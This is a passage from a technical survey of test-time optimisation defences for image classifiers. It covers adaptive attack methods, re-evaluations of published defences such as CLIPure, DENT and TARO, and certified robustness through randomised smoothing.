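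EOT removes only random error. In the example where the attacker computes (1, 3) instead of (1, 0.015), the average of a thousand such gradients is still (1, 3). Wesego and Rooshenas stress this because a paper that reports many EOT samples can look thorough even if every sample leaves out the second derivatives.

### Attacks that avoid the gradient of the loop

A transfer attack from the static model takes little compute, and it exposes defences that only hide the static model's gradients. However, the images it finds cross the static model's decision boundary, which the loop may have moved. The static model can also be a poor source of attack images. Croce and colleagues note that images crafted on one defence's own static model fooled the defence less often than images from an unrelated adversarially trained network. They took this as a sign that the static model was hiding its gradients.

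Gradient-free attacks use only the defended system's output, so vanishing derivatives do not affect them. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the loss rises. Unlike RayS, it needs the classifier's scores, so a defence that inflates confidence can misdirect its search. In the one-dimensional double well, this kind of search would find the boundary at 0 within a few trials.

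Such a search needs far more trials in 3,072 dimensions. Croce and colleagues gave RayS 10,000 queries per image. The slowest defence they studied takes 518 times as long as its static model, so 10,000 queries to it would take as long as more than five million classifications by the static model. Random defences are harder still to search, because a label that changes between runs can send the search in the wrong direction.

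Defences that retrain the model need another approach. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo et al., 2021) studies systems that update their parameters on the incoming test images before labelling them. The attacker's images therefore influence the classifier that labels them. It is also much harder to differentiate through retraining than through purification.

Their solution is to attack a family of models instead of one. If U′ is the set of attacked images and Γ(U) is the model that results from adapting to a set U, the attacker looks for a U′ that does well even in the worst case over nearby sets:

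maximise over U′ the minimum, over all U near U′, of the loss of Γ(U) on U′.

This no longer requires the attacker to track exactly how each change in U′ alters the model, though it looks harder than the original problem. In practice, an attacker can adapt the model to the current images, add the adapted model to a collection, search for images that fool every model in the collection, and repeat. The attack can fail if the collection lacks a model similar to the one the defender ends up with.

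### Attacks with a second goal

Some adaptive attacks also try to control an internal part of the defence. In *ATAC*'s "lure" attack, for instance, the perturbation raises the score that switches the correction on while maximising the loss of the whole system. Raising the score helps because the switch itself gives an attacker no gradient to follow.

Adding a second goal to an attack can also weaken it. AID-purifier changes the image to lower a second network's estimate of how likely it is to be adversarial. The AID-purifier paper tried an attack that combined the classification loss with that estimate, and it did no better than an attack that ignored the defence. Croce and colleagues dropped the second goal, ran BPDA on the complete system and got a stronger attack.

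### The dispute over unrolling

Researchers disagree about which gradient a tester should use. Wesego and Rooshenas argue that a white-box attack must differentiate through the whole loop, including second derivatives, because otherwise it attacks a substitute for the defence. Mirza and colleagues did not do this for ET3 because, they say, unrolling it causes "gradient shattering and memory instabilities", which would handicap the attacker and make the defence look better than it is. They use BPDA and a transfer attack from the static model, each with 5 restarts of 100 steps, and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it. They omit EOT because ET3 is deterministic.

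The exact gradient works better in one of the two small examples and worse in the other, so both concerns are legitimate. Which matters more depends on the loop. The argument against unrolling is weaker for ET3 than for a long loop, because ET3 takes only one or two steps in the tests on LLaVA, so the product has only one or two factors. When the classifier's scores are linear, as the theorem for ET3 assumes, its energy never curves upwards, and no factor I − ηH shrinks distances, at least until ET3 pulls the image back into the permitted ball. In that case the repeated shrinking seen in the double well cannot occur, although large factors could still make the gradient erratic.

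Mirza and colleagues also say they follow the protocol of Croce and colleagues, who combined transfer attacks and BPDA against the 20-step defence by Wu and colleagues. But Croce and colleagues chose a different attack for almost every defence, and they differentiated directly through a defence that takes a single step.

*TARO* is less strict in practice than in principle. For the main results, Wesego and Rooshenas use a one-step approximation of the gradient through the loop, and the basic version of their purifier scores 88.27% under this attack. It scores 71.09% under a fully unrolled AutoAttack with EOT. The basic version of ScoreOpt instead scores higher under the unrolled attack (74.22%) than under the approximate one (64.96%). The two tests also use different attack algorithms, and the unrolled test covers only 128 images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient.

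Lee and Kim provide the clearest comparison. They attacked four defences using BPDA and using gradients through the defence or a shortened version of it. Robust accuracy was 33 to 52 points higher under BPDA for all four. This favours unrolling, but most of these defences repeatedly apply a denoising network rather than optimise an explicit inner objective.

A tester could find out which attack works better on a given defence by running the unrolled attack and BPDA on the same images, with the same budget, loss, restarts and number of steps. If the unrolled attack succeeds much more often, BPDA overestimated the defence's robustness. If it succeeds less often, the tester can shorten the loop one step at a time and see whether the attack recovers, which would support the claim about shattered gradients. Comparing the computed gradient with a finite-difference estimate would reveal a programming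 error, but it would miss a gradient that is correct and still useless, as in the double well, where both values are practically zero.

The tester can count an image as broken if either attack breaks it. The resulting robust accuracy is no higher than under either attack alone.

### What a failed attack proves

The attacker's problem is also non-convex, and no theorem guarantees that PGD finds the worst perturbation in the ball. A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can submit the image and check the label, with repeated runs if the defence is random. A failed attack may mean that the defence is robust or that the search stopped on a plateau. A levelled-off loss doesn't prove that the attack found the worst perturbation, just as it doesn't prove that a purifier reached its optimum.

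*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) tests a purifier with an attack that combines the classification loss with an entropy term, and reports that the gradients diverge when the entropy term dominates. The paper takes the attack's dependence on its settings as evidence that the defence is robust. But diverging gradients show only that this attack fails at those settings, and a real attacker would choose different settings.

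Using more steps and restarts sometimes changes the result. On a dataset of house numbers, Croce and colleagues first measured 29.1% robust accuracy for AID-purifier, and then 25.0% with 1,000 steps and 10 restarts. An attack is faulty if it does worse with many small steps than with a single large one, or if accuracy does not collapse when the perturbation budget is large enough to replace the whole image.

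### Recommendations for testers

Croce and colleagues extend an earlier checklist by Carlini and colleagues (2019) with six steps for defences that adapt at test time:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model and from other models. If no perturbation fools the source model, pass on the one with the highest loss, not the clean image.
2. Use black-box attacks such as Square Attack and RayS to check that the defended system is more robust than its static model.
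3. Where possible, run strong white-box attacks on the full defence. They found APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reliable in most cases when run with several loss functions and restarts.
4. If gradients fail, because the loop is not differentiable or has too many steps, combine APGD with BPDA and try several approximations.
5. If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random seed at each attack step.
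6. Always try to design an attack for the specific defence, and expect it to be stronger than the general ones.

Two of the nine examined papers reported adaptive attacks that were no stronger than the non-adaptive ones. An attacker who knows about a defence can always use an attack that ignores it, so this result suggests that the adaptive attacks were badly designed.

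## What re-evaluations of published defences found

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. They broke six of the seven completely and partially broke the other, Defense-GAN, which replaces the received image with the closest image its generator can produce.

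"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports two attacks on Defense-GAN on MNIST. The first searched the generator's latent codes for images that looked like the clean ones but received the wrong label. Such images exist, and a perfect projection would return them unchanged, so the classifier would still mislabel them. The defence's actual search is imperfect and altered the images enough to make the attack fail. The second attack, which used BPDA on the whole system, succeeded on only 45% of images. Part of the protection therefore came from the defence's failure to converge. That agrees with the finding by Samangouei and colleagues that accuracy under attack falls when the search runs for too long. The remaining 55% is an upper bound on robustness from one early attack on handwritten digits, and a stronger attack might lower it.

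### Nine defences compared with their static models

Croce and colleagues looked for an effective attack on each of nine newer defences and compared the resulting robust accuracy with that of the static model. They left Defense-GAN out of their case study because other researchers had already analysed the older defences. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10. The budget is 8/255, except for the layer offsets of Chen and colleagues, where it is 2/255. The last column shows how many times longer the defended model takes to classify an image.

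| Defence | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Static model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
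| Qian and colleagues | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

All nine defences had lower accuracy under attack than their papers claimed. The drop was 5 to 13 percentage points for the five defences that use an already robust static model, and 36 to 52 points for the four whose static model has little or no robustness of its own.

Comparing each defence with its static model is more informative than the size of the drop in accuracy. One classifier scores 61.0% with its defence and 63.0% without it. None of the first five defences improves on its static model, and four of them score lower.

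The evidence that these defences add nothing is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. Croce and colleagues mostly tested on 1,000 images, which gives an accuracy near 60% a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing both models on the same images reduces the uncertainty in the difference, but deficits of one or two points are still small, and only AID-purifier's deficit of 5.5 points is clearly larger. The accuracies in both columns are also upper bounds. These bounds are tighter for the static models, because testers designed and refined their standard attacks on models of that kind.

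The nine reproductions vary in how closely they match the originals. Wu and colleagues had published no code, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version. With the library's default attack, it scored 69.2% on one large network, in line with the published result. To reproduce the layer-offset defence, they had to train a network and guess undocumented settings. Their copy scored 34.5% under the original type of attack, well short of the claimed 50%. An attack that took account of the offsets cut this to 9.5%, and a stronger version cut it to 5.6%.

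The test of Mao and colleagues' defence has a different weakness. The defence compares each image with others in the same batch, and Croce and colleagues reduced the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit their hardware. The smaller batch may have weakened the defence, although accuracy under their transfer attack on the reduced version was 63.9%, almost exactly the published figure. When they kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker, the defence did not improve on the static model, even under a transfer attack.

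Adversarial examples made on the static model reduced the classifier's accuracy to 63.7% with and without the defence by Alfarra and colleagues. This is lower than the 66.6% result for the defended classifier.

AID-purifier shows how much the choice of dataset can matter. The table gives robust accuracy (%) when the attack targets the static model and when it targets the complete system.

| Dataset | Static model | Defended, transfer attack | Defended, direct attack |
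|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
| House numbers | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |

On house numbers, the longer attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 25.0%, which is still more than double the static model's. But the static model there was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can produce a classifier with over 40% robust accuracy on the same data without a purifier.

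The defence by Yoon and colleagues is the clearest exception to the negative results. It raises an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 33.7%. Its designers had tested it with BPDA, which was unnecessary because the whole procedure is differentiable. Wesego and Rooshenas list a similar figure, 37.27%, under a gradient attack that averages over the defence's noise. In the same list, adversarially trained networks of similar size reach about 65%. The re-evaluation does not separate the effect of lowering the energy from the effects of adding noise and averaging over ten runs, so the gain shows that the full procedure helps an undefended classifier but not whether the optimisation contributes.

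### Defences that retrain on test inputs

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined defences that update the model after the attacker submits the images. Their main attack, described earlier, targets a growing collection of adapted models.

The re-evaluated defences include runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), which retrains the network before each prediction on the training examples most similar to the incoming image. RMC keeps these changes when it processes the next image. Another defence, DENT, takes six gradient steps on the scale and offset parameters of the model's normalisation layers to make its predictions more certain. DENT restores the original model for each new batch.

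Chen, Wu and colleagues also tried two ideas of their own. The first uses a domain adversarial neural network (DANN), a method for adapting a classifier to a new kind of data, and trains a new network for each set of attacked images. The second, transductive adversarial training, repeats adversarial training from scratch after the test images arrive.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as robust accuracy (%). The middle column uses AutoAttack images made on a static model.

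| Defence | Static model | Defended, AutoAttack transfer | Defended, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0 | 94.2 | 8.0 |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3 | 77.9 | 39.6 |
| DENT, most robust of seven networks | 58.0 | 64.4 | 59.3 |
| DANN | 0.0 | 66.6 | 5.5 |
| Transductive adversarial training | 45.3 | 72.1 | 54.1 |

RMC makes an adversarially trained network less robust. Robust accuracy falls by about five points on CIFAR-10 and from 87.7% to 58.8% on MNIST.

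The DENT paper had reported gains of more than 20 points when AutoAttack was run directly on the adapting model. The retest reproduced gains of 21 to 27 points under that attack for all seven networks. Under the strongest attack, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. A simpler attack, PGD on the static model with a loss that favours confident mistakes, did about as well as the attack on a collection of models. AutoAttack images from the same static model worked less well, probably because, as with Kang and colleagues' defence, AutoAttack stops changing an image as soon as the label flips.

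The DANN results show that a tester can easily stop too early. Two versions of the attack differ only in how they combine the losses of the collected models. On MNIST, averaging the losses leaves an accuracy of 79.4%, while using the smallest loss leaves 6.2%. On CIFAR-10, both versions succeed, and averaging is slightly stronger.

Transductive adversarial training is the one positive result, with a gain over the static model of almost nine points on CIFAR-10 and almost eight on MNIST. The defender draws the random numbers for retraining after the attacker has submitted its images, so the attacker never has access to the final model. The attacker must instead train ten substitute models and rely on images that fool them also fooling the final one. The static model is attacked directly, so the comparison is uneven. The gain also depends on keeping the random numbers secret, and the defence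 requires a full adversarial training run for every batch of images.

These tests favoured the defender in several ways. The attacker could not see the defence's internal state between rounds, and the images arrived in their natural order. When Chen, Wu and colleagues let the attacker choose the order in which images entered the batches, they broke DENT completely.

URejectron, another re-evaluated defence, refuses to label inputs that look too unlike its training data. Its proven guarantee applies to families of classifiers of limited complexity. In tests with a deep network on photographs of traffic signs, it worked as intended against images made with PGD. However, it accepted images from another standard attack, which caused many errors, and rejected harmless images that were slightly brighter.

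### CLIPure

CLIPure is the most dramatic recent case, and its designers have published a correction. CLIP turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and chooses the class whose text embedding points in the most similar direction. CLIPure runs its optimisation loop on the image embedding instead of the pixels. The CLIPure-Cos version makes the embedding more similar to that of the text "a photo of a.", which names no class. The CLIPure-Diff version uses a diffusion model from the image generator DALL-E 2 that was trained on embeddings. Both take ten steps.

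Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for their defence's two versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best earlier purifier in their comparison scored 71.7%. One version, CLIPure-Cos, took only 14% more time than CLIP alone. In May 2026, Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing derivatives, and both versions scored 0.0%.

Wesego and Rooshenas were presenting their own defence, so they stood to benefit from this result. But Zhang, Bi and colleagues concede the error in a revised version of *CLIPure*, writing that their main experiments were not a genuine adaptive attack and that the software setting had hidden the gradients. They also ran new tests, using different methods from those of Wesego and Rooshenas. CLIPure-Cos scored 3.32% on CIFAR-10 under the gradient-free Square Attack. CLIPure-Diff held up well under Square Attack but fell to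 0.1% under BPDA.

The contrast between the last two results shows that a gradient-free test alone can make a weak defence look successful. Under Square Attack, CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.89% over 13 datasets, compared with 3.61% for undefended CLIP. Its random noise may have misdirected the attack's search by changing the scores between queries. CLIPure uses only off-the-shelf models and needs no training, so an attacker who guesses the method could build a copy, run BPDA on it and submit the resulting images. Zhang, Bi and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that this version remains effective against black-box attackers.

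The revised paper is inconsistent. Its abstract still gives 91.1%, and a table still lists 94.6% for CLIPure-Diff under BPDA with averaging, although the paper now states that BPDA reduces it to 0.1%. The new comparison with adversarially trained versions of CLIP also looks unreliable. The two trained models, TeCoA and FARE, have exactly the same clean accuracy as CLIPure-Cos on all 13 datasets, including 95.51% on CIFAR-10, where another table gives them 79.6% and 77.7%. The test may have loaded the wrong models, so the reported 56-point lead over TeCoA and FARE means little.

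#### Why CLIPure-Cos does nothing

Zhang, Bi and colleagues also explain why CLIPure-Cos preserves clean accuracy despite a very large step size of 30. The gradient of cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the current embedding, so each large step swings the embedding round. In their account, the loop oscillates instead of converging, and the embedding ends up near its original direction after an even number of steps, such as the ten that CLIPure-Cos uses.

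The same geometry explains the lack of robustness. Let a be the embedding of the received image and b that of the text without a class name. The gradient is a combination of the current embedding and b, so after any number of steps the result has the form

αa + βb.

Up to a common factor, its similarity to the text embedding c of a class is

α(a · c) + β(b · c).

The paper describes b as lying at the centre of the class embeddings, which makes the second term nearly equal for every class. As long as α is positive, the class that CLIP ranked first therefore tends to stay first, for both clean and attacked images. The new results fit this explanation. Over the 13 datasets, CLIP and CLIPure-Cos average 73.48% and 73.45% accuracy on clean images, and 3.61% and 3.56% under Square Attack.

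#### Signs that were visible earlier

In the original results, CLIPure-Diff appeared more robust at a budget of 4/255 than at 2/255 on a dataset of car photographs. This is impossible under the strongest possible attack, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. Zhang, Bi and colleagues first attributed the result to randomness in the diffusion model, but now attribute it mainly to the missing derivatives.

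The original evidence also included a plot in which clean and robust accuracy both levelled off as the number of steps increased, which the paper interpreted as a balance between the two. The attack used for the plot was faulty, so the plateau gave no information about robustness.

Tuning may have made the problem worse, because choosing the version that scores highest under a faulty attack can favour whichever one hides the gradient best. The defence's designers first tried many step sizes and other settings without fixing the length of the embeddings, and struggled to exceed 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The final version, which used embeddings of fixed length, scored 72.6%.

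### TARO and AAOpt

Wesego and Rooshenas's tests of their own defences deserve the same scrutiny. Their earlier defence, AAOpt, resembles ScoreOpt but adds a network, trained on adversarial perturbations, that estimates how likely the difference between the received and cleaned images is to be an attack. TARO-2 is the basic version of TARO, with two noise levels, and TARO-2-AA adds that network.

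The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an ordinary classifier that scores 0.0% without a purifier. The first attack is PGD with a one-step approximation of the loop's gradient, on 512 images per trial. The second is AutoAttack through the full loop, on 128 images. Both attacks average over the defence's randomness.

| Defence | One-step gradient | Full loop |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt, basic version | 64.96 | 74.22 |
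| AAOpt | 85.12 | 85.54 |
| TARO-2 | 88.27 | 71.09 |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91 | 87.50 |

TARO-2's drop of 17 points is too large to be sampling error alone, since the standard error at 71% with 128 images is about 4 points. The one-step attack was not the strongest available, so 88.27% should not serve as TARO-2's robust accuracy. The highest score in the paper's main comparison, 88.57%, came from a version with three noise levels, which the full-loop test did not include.

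When each defence is judged by its lower result, TARO-2's lead over ScoreOpt shrinks from 23 points to 6, a gap close to what chance could produce. TARO-2's lead over the best adversarially trained network of the same size in the main comparison, which scores 66.01%, is about 5 points.

The results for AAOpt and TARO-2-AA hardly differ between the two attacks. This could mean that the attack network provides real protection, or that the same feature of these defences hinders both attacks. The claim that TARO-2-AA beats AAOpt in the full-loop test is based on a difference of 2 percentage points, or two or three images out of 128.

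A further test uses DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues (2025) that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which tend to survive purification because a denoiser treats them as natural. The attack limits its changes using a measure of how similar two images look, rather than a fixed limit on each pixel. DiffPure and a single-step denoiser both score 0.0% against it, while AAOpt scores 85.41% and TARO-2-AA 90.10%. When Wesego and Rooshenas made the images against DiffPure and then tested AAOpt and TARO-2-AA on them, the scores rose to 93.2% and 94.7%.

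These results suggest that an attack that defeats DiffPure need not work on a defence with an explicit objective. But the direct test used only 64 images in each of three trials, and the gap between the two defences was about three images. Both contain the attack network, so the results do not show how TARO-2 would perform without it.

Other results vary more than the headline figures. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, TARO-2 scores 69.21%, ten points below the basic ScoreOpt. Adding a term that penalises disagreement between the noise levels raises TARO-2's score to 88.99%. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, TARO-2 scores 72.3%, ScoreOpt 69.5% and AAOpt 66.4%.

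TARO-2, like ScoreOpt, uses different settings for different attacks, with noise levels up to 0.25 against PGD and up to 0.5 against BPDA.

TARO's loop treats the target image as fixed while computing each update, which could have hidden gradients from the attacker. Removing this shortcut lowered TARO-2's score only from 88.27% to 86.51%, which supports the defence. But that comparison also used the one-step attack, so it cannot explain the lower result from the full loop.

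### Robustness already in the static model

Another interpretation, that test-time optimisation amplifies whatever robustness the static model already has, fits the results for ET3 on LLaVA only if the gain is measured in points. Against an attacker who knows about the defence, ET3 added about 9 points to the average score with an adversarially trained encoder and under 4 with an ordinary one, but the proportional gain was much larger with the ordinary encoder. The test used 200 samples, and the attacks came from ET3's own designers.

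For a more direct test, two of the re-evaluations each applied one defence to several static models of different strength on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy (%). The weaker attack is a transfer attack for Wu and colleagues' defence, and AutoAttack run directly on the adapting model for DENT.

| Defence | Static model | Defended, weaker attack | Defended, strongest attack | Change from static |
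|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 | −2.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.2 | 0.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.2 | +0.2 |
| DENT | 58.0 | 78.8 | 59.3 | +1.3 |
| DENT | 57.3 | 80.1 | 58.4 | +1.1 |
| DENT | 54.9 | 76.5 | 55.8 | +0.9 |
| DENT | 53.6 | 75.9 | 55.8 | +2.2 |
| DENT | 51.8 | 77.2 | 54.2 | +2.4 |
| DENT | 42.4 | 69.7 | 44.1 | +1.7 |
| DENT | 39.7 | 62.8 | 39.1 | −0.6 |

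Neither defence gives more robust models a larger gain. The differences in the last column are small enough to come from the choice of images or attack, and they show no trend with the robustness of the static model. Even under the weaker attack, Wu and colleagues' defence appears to help the least robust network most.

Amplification also cannot explain the results of Yoon and colleagues' defence, which reaches 33.7%, or TARO-2, which reaches 71.09%, because their classifiers have no measurable robustness of their own. Both defences use a separately trained model of natural images, which can supply information that the classifier lacks. ET3, DENT and Wu and colleagues' defence compute their objectives from the classifier's own outputs. It is reasonable to expect the results of such defences to depend on how good the classifier's gradients already are. So far, though, the evidence of a substantial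 gain comes only from ET3, and the two comparisons on CIFAR-10 found almost no gain.

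## Certificates that do not depend on convergence

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound. Two methods can certify a system that contains an optimisation loop. Randomised smoothing treats the loop as a black box and certifies a vote over many runs. Equilibrium networks restrict the weights so that the loop has a single, stable end point.

### Voting over noisy copies

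To smooth a classifier, the defender makes many copies of the received image, adds separate Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let F(x) = f(P(x)) be the whole defended system, with its loop. Suppose F gives label A to a noisy copy of x with probability at least p_A, which is above one half. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove, the most likely label is then A for every input x + δ with

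‖δ‖₂ < R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on x and one on x + δ. The clouds overlap, so a label that is common in the first cannot be very rare in the second. To find out how rare it can become, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst F that still fits p_A. That F gives label A to the points on the side facing away from δ, which lose the most probability when the cloud moves. The boundary of this region is flat and at right angles to δ, so the probability of A in the second cloud is

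Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Any other F that is consistent with p_A gives A at least as large a share of the vote after the perturbation. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.2 leaves A with at least 68% of the vote. At length 0.32, the guaranteed share falls to one half, so R = 0.32.

The argument uses no property of F except p_A. The theorem allows "any deterministic or random function", so the loop may stop after five steps, oscillate around a minimum or add its own noise. But it must take only the noisy copy as input. If its objective compares the candidate with the received image, as ScoreOpt's fidelity term does, the objective must use the noisy copy instead. The loop must also start from the same state each time. RMC keeps what it learns from one image for the next, so it would need a reset before every copy.

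In the double-well example with a step size of 0.1, the loop preserves the sign of the input, so F labels a noisy copy of 0.1 "positive" with probability Φ(0.1/σ), and R is exactly 0.1. The attack of 0.2 that flips the label is outside this radius, as it should be. In the variant where the static model switches labels at 0.3, smoothing the static model alone gives a clean input of 1 a radius of 0.7. Including the loop increases the radius to 1, because the basin boundary is further from the input than the static model's threshold.

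### The price in noise and computing time

Since an ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 1.5/255. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Certifying that radius with σ = 0.25 would require F to mislabel fewer than two in a trillion noisy copies of the image.

More noise lowers this requirement but makes the images harder to classify. With σ = 1, a p_A of 96% would be enough for 8/255, but a strong classifier given denoised CIFAR-10 images at that noise level labels only about half of them correctly. Cohen and colleagues show that no proof from the same information can guarantee a larger radius, because for any perturbation longer than R, some F with the same class probabilities changes its label.

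The defender also has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to bound its probability from below with 99.9% confidence. If 90.3% of the 100,000 copies receive the label, the bound is about 90%. Even if all of them do, the certified radius is only 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

On 2019 hardware, certification without an inner loop took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Adding a loop of five steps for each of 100,000 copies of an image requires 500,000 gradient steps. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that a newer graphics processor denoised and classified 825 CIFAR-10 images a second. If one gradient step took as long as one of those passes, certifying an image would take ten minutes, and certifying the 10,000 test images would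 take 70 days on a single processor. Real gradient steps are slower because they also need a backward pass, and ScoreOpt with score regularisation denoises two images at every step.

Labelling an image without certifying it takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image but abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force the system to abstain by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

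### Certified results with diffusion models

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed system labels correctly and certifies to at least r. It depends on how accurately F classifies images with added Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 14, compared with 0.32 for the certified perturbation in the example. Ordinary classifiers fail on such images, so Carlini and colleagues pass each noisy copy once through a diffusion model and classify the denoised result.

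On ImageNet, they certified 71.1% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using existing models without retraining them. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, that radius guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of only a third of 1/255. The classifier's accuracy on clean images is 88.6% without smoothing, 82.8% with smoothing at σ = 0.25, and 60.0% at σ = 1.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, drop the separate classifier. A diffusion model denoises the image once for each possible label, and the system chooses the label that gives the smallest error. They first derived a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the image changes. It certified an average radius of only 0.156, so they adapted the method to noisy images and added smoothing.

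The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, using the best noise level for each radius. DensePure is an earlier method that denoises in several steps and takes a vote.

| ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | DensePure | Chen, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 43.0 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 70.7 |
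| 0.75 | 3.5/255 | 32.0 | 48.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 22 or 23 | 35.5 | 37.4 | 38.2 |

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested 512 images, so their figures have standard errors of about two points, and their lead at the smallest and largest radii could be due to chance. The method also needs a lot of computation. One certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels, which multiply to 100 million network evaluations, although the paper's figure is a billion.

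*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method. They point out that a denoised copy equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on, and the difference grows with σ. They search for the noise that makes this error most harmful and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

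#### Whether more steps help

Smoothing allows a fair test of extra denoising steps because it measures accuracy under random noise and doesn't require an attack on the denoising loop, so missing derivatives like those in the CLIPure tests could not have inflated the result.

Carlini and colleagues found that one denoising pass worked better than the full random process of a diffusion model. Each step of the full process adds fresh noise, and the model fills in details that belong to other classes. However, a deterministic sampler with 18 steps did better than a single pass. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, the sampler raised accuracy on noisy images from 81.3% to 85.0% at σ = 0.25 and from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1. It calls the diffusion model 35 times per image, so certifying with it would require 35 times as much computation for denoising.

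*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) attributes a similar problem on ImageNet to the variance that extra random steps add. Running the random steps five times for each noisy copy and taking a vote raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The vote makes the leading label more likely on images that the system usually classifies correctly, and those are the images that yield certificates.

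### Loops that look at the image more than once

Ordinary smoothing adds noise once and then lets the loop run on the noisy copy. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, extend the proof to systems that return to the received image at every step, provided that each look has its own noise. If look i uses noise of standard deviation σ_i, the whole sequence has the same certificate as a single look with

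1/σ² = 1/σ_1² + 1/σ_2² + … + 1/σ_k².

Five noisy observations at σ_i = 0.56 are equivalent to one at 0.25. Later steps may depend in any way on the results of earlier steps without reducing the certified radius.

Lyu and colleagues use this in a two-step defence against ℓ∞ attacks. The first step examines a noisy copy of the image and produces a mask that fades out the parts that matter little for the label. An ℓ∞ attacker then has fewer pixels to work through and can do less damage, so the second step needs less noise. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, the standard deviation of the noise in the second step halves. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by up to 1.6 points over ordinary smoothing. However, the first step uses part of the noise budget, and masking brings no such benefit against an ℓ2 attacker, who can concentrate the perturbation on the remaining pixels.

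Adapting the noise level σ to the image is riskier. Alfarra and colleagues proposed this in 2022, separately from their anti-adversary layer, but Lyu and colleagues note that the main version of the method is unsound. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds only when the clean and attacked images have the same σ. If σ depends on the image, the attacked version may get a different value, in which case the radius computed for the clean image no longer applies.

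### A purifier that borrows from certification

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, take their definition of robustness from certification but do not compute certificates. Their system uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an image into a short code and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. The classifier takes the code as input. At test time, a loop changes the pixels so that the autoencoder can rebuild the image more accurately and the code becomes more typical.

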